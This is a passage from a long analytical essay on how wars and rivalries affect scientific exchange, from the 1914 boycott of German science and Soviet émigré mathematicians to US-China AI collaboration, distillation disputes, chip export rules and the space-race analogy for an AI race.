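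The war could have reduced output in other ways, by drafting students or turning chemists to weapons. But the result holds when chemists are left out, when the comparison stays within one field on one side of the war, and after allowing for each country's war deaths. It is less certain that enmity caused the loss. Scientists who had relied on their allies' frontier work also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on their enemies', and the difference could be due to chance. Part of the damage may have come from losing foreign contacts in general.

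The estimate is also a comparison between groups of scientists, so it does not measure the total loss to science. Fewer papers by biochemists might have left more space in journals for others. But scientists who had depended on the enemy also produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination, and they introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. One term from the period, "magnetron", appears 9,638 times in American patents.

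### When Soviet isolation ended

*Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) used data on 800,000 translations to study the reverse case, in which exchange increased after communism collapsed. Translations from Western languages into those of the communist countries quadrupled after the collapse and quickly approached Western levels, especially in the applied and social sciences. Translations between communist countries' languages fell by two thirds. This is good evidence that governments, rather than a lack of interested readers, had kept Western books out. But a translation shows only that an idea became available, not that anyone used it.

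The effects of separation can be studied more closely in mathematics, because Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for so long that they specialised in different fields. Soviet authorities read their mathematicians' letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. After Victor Kac left for the United States in 1977, he and his former supervisor in Moscow had to publish their joint work under the Italian pseudonyms Gatti and Viniberghi. Borjas and Doran report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

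More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the USSR collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They were far more productive than the average mathematician in either country. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he asked a visitor from the Soviet Union, where people had done a lot of work on such questions. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Americans even began to cite old Soviet papers more, although English translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades.

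If ideas were all that mattered, the Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields should have gained most. Borjas and Doran tested this by comparing the mix of fields in which each American had published before 1990 with the Soviet mix. They expressed the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if the two mixes are unrelated and 1 if they match. After 1992, an American with full overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with none. By 2008 this had added up to

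0.13 × 17 years = 2.2 papers

The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that time, so the loss was about a third. But few people were in that position. The highest overlap among the ten most prolific Americans was about 0.6, which would mean losing roughly a fifth of the average output. Americans whose work overlapped more with the Soviets' also became more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing.

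The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer published, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole grew much. They attribute this to a shortage of jobs and journal space. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates at the strongest mathematics departments fell from 3,740 to 3,613 in the early 1990s, just as the émigrés were applying. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12 per cent in 1991. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, output in Soviet-style fields fell most where many good émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians competed for space in international journals.

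This complicates the claim that exchange benefits everyone. Any number of people can use a theorem, but only one can hold a given university post, so the Americans best placed to learn from the newcomers were also the easiest to replace. Mathematicians in 1992 gained access to Soviet papers but had to compete for jobs with the people who wrote them, whereas the biochemists who lost access to German papers in 1914 kept their jobs. Most of the harm probably came from competition for jobs, so the study is a weak argument against exchanging papers or data. It better explains why some scientists might privately prefer that their rivals not emigrate.

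Counting papers also makes it hard to detect a gain when journals have limited space. The émigrés' work attracted somewhat more citations than the work it replaced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The United States did well in relative terms, since it gained hundreds of excellent mathematicians whom the Soviet Union had trained.

### American-Chinese tension

Studies of American-Chinese tension have so far found much smaller effects than those of 1914. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), a working paper by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, used scientists' CVs and publications to compare people more and less exposed to the tension, before and after it rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American PhD programme. Those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in America afterwards.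 Many went to other English-speaking countries.

As a result, scientists in China cited American work much less, while American scientists cited Chinese work as often as before. The average productivity of researchers in China did not measurably fall. In the United States, the output of ethnically Chinese scientists fell by 2 to 6 per cent.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, began investigating grant holders for undisclosed foreign ties. Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the effect on research in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024). The study covers more than 113,000 scientists and compares those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, particularly when the researchers weighted papers by citations.

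These effects are smaller partly because nobody has to wait 500 days for a journal any more. Chinese scientists can read an American paper on the day it appears. In the United States, the measured damage came mainly from students going elsewhere and scientists becoming more cautious. Both studies also cover only the first few years, while the American biochemists' losses lasted at least until 1930.

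### Suspending exchanges over Sakharov

The American National Academy of Sciences chose a more limited break in 1980. That January, the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, a foreign associate of the academy, to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. In February the academy's council suspended joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension. It let individual scientists decide whether to travel. Thousands of Western scientists also pledged to avoid official exchanges in protest at the treatment of Soviet dissidents.

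The Allied boycott had punished German scientists for what many of them had signed, whereas the American academy wanted to press the Soviet government on behalf of one scientist, Sakharov, and deliberately kept some contacts open. In 1981 a new committee of the academy began meeting Soviet scientists to discuss arms control, a far more sensitive subject than any in the suspended seminars. The academies resumed their joint programme in the mid-1980s, and Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986.

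It is hard to credit the suspension with his release, which came nearly seven years later, when Gorbachev was freeing other dissidents too. The suspension probably did little harm to research either, because Soviet and American scientists already very rarely wrote papers together.

### CERN and ITER after 2022

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began working with Soviet physicists in the 1960s and continued after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew the laboratory's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists from Russian institutes were still involved in CERN's work at the time. CERN's partners had to take over Russian maintenance duties and replace equipment Russia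 had promised for an upgrade.

The dispute also delayed journal publication for about a year. The large experiments released their results only as preprints because the physicists could not agree whether to print the names of Russian institutes beside their authors. They eventually agreed to list the authors without the institutes.

CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections. Russia pays most of the institute's budget, but the institute is formally an international organisation, and CERN member states that wanted to preserve some contact could rely on that legal distinction.

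ITER, the fusion project that grew out of the 1985 summit, kept Russia as a full member. Its founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Members contribute most of their share as equipment, and the reactor can't work without the Russian parts. In February 2023, a year into the war, a Russian magnet coil nine metres across arrived at the site in southern France from St Petersburg. CERN's machines were already running, so it could continue without Russia, though with some loss.

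### Are some fields safe enough to share?

*Finding Safe Zones for Science*, a 2021 essay by Valerie Karplus, Granger Morgan and David Victor in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes choosing subjects for American-Chinese cooperation by how much both countries would gain from working together instead of separately, and by how likely the work is to cause or worsen a political quarrel. Radio astronomy, basic biology and neutrino research promise large gains at low risk, while telecommunications equipment and quantum encryption score poorly on both criteria.

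For valuable but high-risk subjects, the essay recommends "political engineering", which means making sure that influential people in each country benefit from the project and will defend it. Its main example is a clean energy research centre that the two countries set up under President Obama. The centre's work on capturing carbon from coal plants drew on years of American government funding spread from West Virginia to New Mexico. The programme survived the first Trump administration's quarrels with China but was not renewed after 2020. The essay also suggests changing the subject slightly where that helps, for instance by studying how to control future animal-borne diseases instead of the origins of COVID-19.

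Karplus, Morgan and Victor write as scientists who want more cooperation, and they offer examples rather than measurements. They argue that successful cooperation must start with a wisely chosen subject and is likely to last best where the gains are large and the political risk is low. The record since 2022 does not support this very well. Particle physics is one of their safe subjects, yet CERN ended its agreement with Russia. Cooperation on the space station has continued, even though the station depends on rockets, which have obvious military uses.

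Their advice about political support fits the record better. In 2014 the United States could not get its astronauts to the space station without Russia, and ITER's other members would have had to build Russia's components themselves. Cospas-Sarsat, the satellite rescue system, would have found fewer crashed aircraft if either superpower had left. In each case, a side that ended the cooperation in protest would have hurt itself quickly and visibly. Third countries were also involved, which made staying in easier to defend. But a government that expects a quarrel may refuse to become so dependent, as Congress in effect did when it restricted NASA's dealings with China.

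The United States and China have since moved towards sorting science by field. In December 2024 they renewed their general science agreement, first signed in 1979, for five years. The new version covers basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies. Officials will have to keep revising that boundary, because subjects move across it. The essay places fundamental quantum physics among the safest subjects and quantum encryption among the most dangerous, and warns that progress in the physics could quickly change the encryption.

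## What do American and Chinese AI researchers still share?

American and Chinese scientists worked closely together until the communist revolution of 1949, then gradually lost touch. In 1966 the American National Academy of Sciences and two other scholarly bodies set up a committee to restore contact, but it made no progress during Mao's Cultural Revolution. *An “Exceedingly Delicate Undertaking”*, Millwood's history of these efforts, shows how politics decided who went first. The first two American scientists to get Chinese visas, in 1971, were linked to a group that had often criticised American policy. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted more moderate Americans involved, so when the first delegation of Chinese scientists was due in the United States, he made its funding and security conditional on the committee co-hosting the visit.

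### A science agreement without AI

President Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a general science agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. Government agencies then made about 30 protocols and 40 smaller agreements under it, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

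American critics came to think China gained more, as earlier critics had thought about the Soviet exchanges. In 2017 American officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while 469 American students were in China. Negotiators could not settle new terms in time, and the agreement lapsed in August 2024.

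The narrower version that the two governments signed that December covers only work between governments, such as sharing data from earthquake sensors, an American official told reporters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), a Chinese account, lists climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality among the subjects that stayed in. The governments removed AI, among other subjects.

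AI researchers probably lost little from the changes to the U.S.-China science and technology agreement. Universities and companies do most AI research, and they never needed the agreement to write papers together. The new text went largely unnoticed when it came out in April 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

### Joint papers

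Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that they also work together on AI safety, although Americans do most of that research without foreign co-authors.

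The number of joint AI papers by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose by only 2.1 per cent in 2021, according to Stanford University figures quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Marina Zhang, who studies innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, found that collaboration on AI between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

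*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined. The growth of research inside China explains most of this decline better than political tension does, because the share of joint papers can fall without anyone ending a collaboration. If Chinese researchers write 10 of their 100 papers with foreigners, and some years later 20 of 300, joint work has doubled while its share has dropped from 10 per cent to under 7. If security policy had been the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology, but it fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology.

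Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, allowed for such growth. For each year they estimated how many papers two countries would have written together if every country had kept its total of joint papers but found its partners at random. They then calculated

z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation of the random results

American-Chinese papers and citations both increased between 2000 and 2021, but they fell further and further below the numbers expected by chance. The z-score measures this gap in standard deviations, so if chance would give 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 50, and the real number is 800, z is −4. The relative decline began long before the chip controls of 2022 or the investigations of Chinese-born scientists in 2018, so those policies cannot have started it. Ties between most of the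 other big producers of AI research also weakened relative to chance, which suggests that rivalry is only part of the reason.

More recent figures come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found that 141 of the papers accepted in 2025 involved laboratories in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Knight used an AI coding tool to sort the papers, so the counts may be a little off.

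### Do joint papers turn out better?

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024) compared joint papers with papers that researchers in each country wrote without co-authors from the other. It matched papers by year, number of authors and the institution of the last author, who usually runs the laboratory. From 2000 to 2021, papers led from China received more citations in their first two years if they had an American co-author. Papers led from the United States received more citations with a Chinese co-author only towards the end of the period.

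This does not prove that working together made the papers better, because researchers choose which projects to share. A professor with one promising idea and one dull one will probably take the promising one to a colleague in the other country. The advantage persisted when the team compared papers by the same last author, so better laboratories collaborating more does not fully explain it. But that comparison does not account for differences in quality among one professor's ideas.

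A joint paper may also draw more citations because its co-authors have contacts in two countries. The team tried to allow for this by leaving out citations from the lead author's own country, but for an American-led paper that still counts every citation a Chinese co-author attracts in China. Better evidence of quality comes from the top AI conferences, which accepted joint papers at higher rates although their reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. The joint projects may still have been stronger from the start.

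Much of the joint work depends on scientists who have moved between the two countries. Scientists in China who had previously worked in the United States had American co-authors on 54 per cent of their later papers, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists who had not. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that fewer Chinese students went to American universities after 2016, which may reduce the number of joint papers years later even without any new restriction. The study's data end before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show whether the citation advantage lasted through the commercial race that followed.

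### The NeurIPS dispute

Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common author affiliation on papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA. On 23 March 2026, the American foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that would have excluded some of China's largest technology companies. These included the electronics maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review, to people representing institutions under American sanctions. It had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

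Four days later the foundation reversed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

By then the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest scientific federation, had announced a boycott. It stopped paying for scientists to attend and said it would not count papers accepted in 2026 when it assessed their work. It continued the boycott after the apology. The China Computer Federation, which had also called for a boycott, accepted the explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. One Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared for their careers.

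After the First World War, Allied scientists deliberately excluded German colleagues from their meetings. In this case, a mistaken link set off a boycott that mainly penalized the Chinese association's own members. The damage to the conference itself seems limited, since its rules again allow most Chinese institutions to take part.

### Visas and travel

The State Department threatened in 2025 to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and some American scientists have become wary of contact that is still legal. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The AI conference NeurIPS has put its main 2026 meeting in Sydney, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, so authors can attend without an American visa.

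The Chinese government restricts travel too. In March 2026 it reportedly stopped the founders of Manus, a start-up that the American company Meta was buying, from leaving the country (The Register, 2026).

The United States still relies heavily on researchers who came from China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes an enduring American strength "built on Chinese talent". But more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). American laboratories therefore have more to learn from visits than they did twenty years ago, but visits have become harder.

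### Models anyone can download

The biggest exchange is through open-weight models, which researchers can share without a visa. When a company publishes one, a rival can run it the same day, study how it behaves and train it further for other uses. Cold War scientists had nothing like this. Ufimtsev's book gave American engineers a theory, but they needed years, better computers and a government contract to turn it into an aircraft. Developers of open-weight models do usually withhold the training data and much of the software used to make them.

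American and Chinese researchers and companies use each other's models. Knight counted 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2025 that featured Meta's open-weight Llama models. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built a coding model on one from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. In October, Amazon began offering a model from the Chinese company Zhipu on its cloud service and sharing the revenue with Zhipu, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

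Shortly before a Chinese internet conference in early November 2026, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 model available to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). American companies can therefore use R1 through Microsoft's cloud, although federal civilian agencies may not.

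The American research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Researchers measure such a lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain level on a set of tests and an open-weight model matching it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed, so the lag is also a rough measure of how far China is behind. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with a Chinese open-weight model appearing soon after each new American frontier model.

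The real gap may be wider than four months, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests and American companies often use new models internally before releasing them. But even an eight-month gap would be far shorter than the 15 years between the first flight of the Soviet engine on which the RD-180 was based and the first American launch with an RD-180.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and collects its answers. The weaker model then reads each answer and, at every word, predicts what comes next. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce

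loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the answer's first word, p₂ to the second, and so on through all n words. Suppose a two-word answer had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a loss of 1.50. If training raises them to 0.9 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.31, and the weaker model has become much more likely to give that answer itself. (In practice models work with fragments of words.) Over many thousands of varied answers, it can pick up ways of solving problems as well as particular phrases.

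Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can be done openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, many of them generated with the help of its R1 model, to improve smaller models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. It published the results and allowed anyone to distil R1.

The dispute concerns closed models, whose owners usually forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competitors. OpenAI said that same month it had signs that DeepSeek had used its models' answers this way. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios,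 accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale.

DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It also said that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, which contain text written by other AI systems. This reply does not address Anthropic's later accusation. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters when Anthropic published that accusation, and the Chinese government has rejected the American charges as groundless.

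Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and a large number of questions does not show how much a model learned from the answers. There is also independent evidence for DeepSeek's published method, in which R1's underlying model attempted problems with checkable answers and was rewarded for correct attempts. Within days of R1's release, researchers in Berkeley used a similar method to teach a small model a number puzzle for about $30 of computing. Distillation may have saved Chinese companies time and money, but it is unlikely to explain all their progress.

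Calling distillation theft also goes further than the facts require. Soviet spies took documents that nobody had offered them, while distillation uses answers that a company sells to the public, though this use often breaches the company's terms. Writers and publishers make a similar complaint about how American AI companies used their books and articles.

### Chips and rented computing

The US government has concentrated on controlling the equipment needed to build models. It barred the most advanced chips from China in 2022, then relaxed the policy slightly in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider licences for some chips case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the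 number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also stop unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely.

The best chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and its American maker, Nvidia, has since produced better ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, but he was defending US chip policy.

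Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The US government had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule released on 16 November 2026 largely ended this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers customers that train models for those companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

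Officials calculate these units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip
12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the licence threshold at about 750 chips. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same processing speed as those chips but slower connections between them. The threshold is a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3, which it released in December 2024. Chinese researchers can still rent enough computing power for many experiments, but not enough to train a new frontier model without a licence.

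American AI companies have also closed their services to Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever they operate. The number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic has counted suggests that such bans are hard to enforce.

### What companies no longer publish

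Secrecy about methods began as a commercial decision and affects American rivals as much as Chinese ones. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind would hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on a Stanford index of how much leading AI companies disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although Stanford had also changed the questions.

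Companies also hide parts of what their models produce. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning steps, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The full steps would have been especially useful for distillation.

DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's reasoning method, and American researchers could test it as soon as they had read the paper. DeepSeek is open partly because it is behind. Giving its work away can win it users and recruits, and it has less to lose than a leader does. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed, and other Chinese companies may do the same if they catch up.

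American and Chinese researchers still share published ideas and many finished models. Distillation also transfers some abilities against the model owner's wishes. They share much less about how to prepare training data, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, or recognise that an expensive training run is going wrong. Companies rarely publish this knowledge, and engineers learn much of it by doing the work, so it spreads mainly when they change jobs. A laboratory that downloads or distils a rival's model can catch up with what the rival has already released, but it still has to work out how to build the next model.

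## Does the space race show that an AI race should be run, or that winning it matters little?

Researchers now measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. How much the gap matters depends on whether AI development is a race that one country can win. Americans who think one country can win often cite the race to the Moon, and their critics draw the opposite lesson from it.

### From China's 2017 plan to the "Sputnik moment"

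The comparison entered AI policy in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS told Americans that they stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea's later use. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

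When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's "Sputnik moment". Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase there and called R1 a wake-up call (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

The Sputnik label fits R1 badly, because R1 showed Americans that their lead was short, not that they were behind. When Sputnik launched in October 1957, the United States had never put anything into orbit, whereas R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this point in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* and put the American lead at three to six months.

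### "Just like we won the space race"

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, compares the AI race to the space race. It begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. "Just like we won the space race", it continues, it is "imperative" that the United States and its allies win this one. In a preface quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

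The introduction doesn't explain why AI resembles the space race. The policies that follow are cutting regulation, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI abroad. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version from the Washington think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. According to Fortune (2025), the launch was a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race", co-hosted by Sacks's own podcast.

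Sacks has also compared the AI race directly to the space race. He thinks AI matters far more, because it will decide "who reshapes the global economy" and which countries are this century's superpowers, as ZNetwork quotes him. Since then he has cited the AI race mainly to argue against regulation. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, from June 2026, he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts", and that it could lose its lead if AI needed approval the way medicines do. A month later a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first in a ranking of coding models. Sacks blamed proposals for government approval of new models and bans on data centres, and wrote "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

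By Sacks' own rough estimates, the American lead had grown since January 2025. He had also been much calmer in August 2025, when, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five American companies were competing closely and that no single superintelligence seemed likely to capture all the value. If that is right, second place is quite comfortable, at least for a company. He could reply that competing companies under one government do not threaten each other as rival states do, but that reply depends on military power, and the slogan contains no detail about it.

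### The argument for racing

The argument for running an AI race has three premises: the space race had a winner, winning gave the United States a lasting advantage, and AI is a contest of the same kind with more at stake. If all three are true, the United States should put winning ahead of most other goals, as it did in the 1960s.

### How Kennedy chose the finish line

The United States won the race to the Moon, but only after President Kennedy had looked for a race it could win. His predecessor, Eisenhower, had not wanted a race. When his science advisers estimated in December 1960 that a landing would cost at least $26 billion more than simpler flights and could not happen before 1975, Eisenhower answered that he couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the Moon.

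Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and suggested a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, or a Moon landing with or without a crew.

The advisers mostly looked for the event in which the Soviet head start counted least. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Dryden wrote that NASA was trying to do in under three years what had taken the Soviets seven in orbital flight. He doubted that they were far ahead on a crewed moon landing, and thought the United States might attempt one in 1967. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, also named a landing as the first dramatic project that Americans could win. In his letter to the vice president, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961) gave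 the Americans "an excellent chance" of landing first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, and both countries would have to build one almost from scratch. NASA's head, James Webb, then proposed the end of the decade as the deadline, which left two spare years, according to *The NASA Position*.

Kennedy made the Moon landing the finish line of the space race. Logsdon, a historian of the decision, found that NASA's planners had already chosen it as a goal in mid-1959 because it would make them solve the full range of problems in spaceflight. But if Kennedy had chosen a different finish line, such as the first person in orbit or the first space station, the Soviet Union would have won. According to the JFK Library (2020), he settled on the Moon to focus and mobilise a lagging programme. It worked very well for that purpose, but this does not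 show that a technology has a finish line of its own.

### What the landing did for American power

The Moon landing had very little effect on military power. Logsdon notes that early advocates of a Moon flight tended to argue for it on military grounds. However, neither country ever found a military use that it wanted to pursue. In January 1967 both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans military bases on the Moon and national claims to its territory. They agreed to these rules two and a half years before the landing, when neither knew who would get there first, so the winner gained no land and no special right to make the law.

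The Moon rocket was also a poor weapon. It ran partly on liquid hydrogen, which crews had to load shortly before launch, while a missile has to stand ready for years. In 1972 the two governments froze their land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. These totals exaggerate Soviet strength, because the United States had more warheads and better submarines. Still, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in a central class of weapon in the same years that it lost the race to the Moon.

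Spy satellites mattered much more than Apollo. In the late 1950s the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to the news site Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. Photographs from the Corona satellites helped show in 1961 that the real number was tiny. The satellites gave the United States a real advantage, but they came from a secret programme unrelated to Apollo, and the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites by 1962.

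Kennedy mainly wanted prestige. In *Overton Brooks to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), Brooks, who chaired the House space committee, urged a strong civil programme as proof of "unequivocal leadership". DPLA's *International Politics* quotes Kennedy telling Congress that no project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind". In November 1962 he told Webb privately that beating the Soviets was what justified the expense. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* quotes him as saying, "I'm not that interested in space."

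Prestige may have helped the United States with countries choosing sides in the Cold War, though it is hard to say how much. The commercial lead in satellites disappeared within about a decade, and Kantor and Whalley found only modest economic effects. So the space race, which the Action Plan cites, gives little support to the claim that winning brought a lasting advantage.

### What would count as winning in AI?

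Space engineers had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, Max Scott points out that AI development has no definite endpoint. Many people name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal, roughly meaning an AI system that can match humans at a wide range of tasks, but researchers do not agree on how to define or recognise it.

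Americans who want to win the AI race disagree about what winning means. Several officials under President Biden thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to bring lasting dominance. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks, quoted in Transformer, says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

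These goals lead to opposite policies. If the race is to build AGI, the United States should keep its best chips away from China, as Anthropic has urged, but if the race is for market share, it should sell them to China, as Nvidia and Sacks have argued. Both camps can say they are trying to win a race, and the history of Apollo gives no way to choose between them.

AI may well matter more than a Moon landing, perhaps because it can win wars or speed up its own development. But Apollo could do neither, so anyone whose argument relies on those abilities needs evidence about AI itself, not the space race.

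### The argument that second place costs little

People who think winning matters little also cite the space race. Countries that lost it, or never entered, still got weather pictures, satellite navigation and in some cases rocket engines. They argue that AI is likely to spread even faster, because open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

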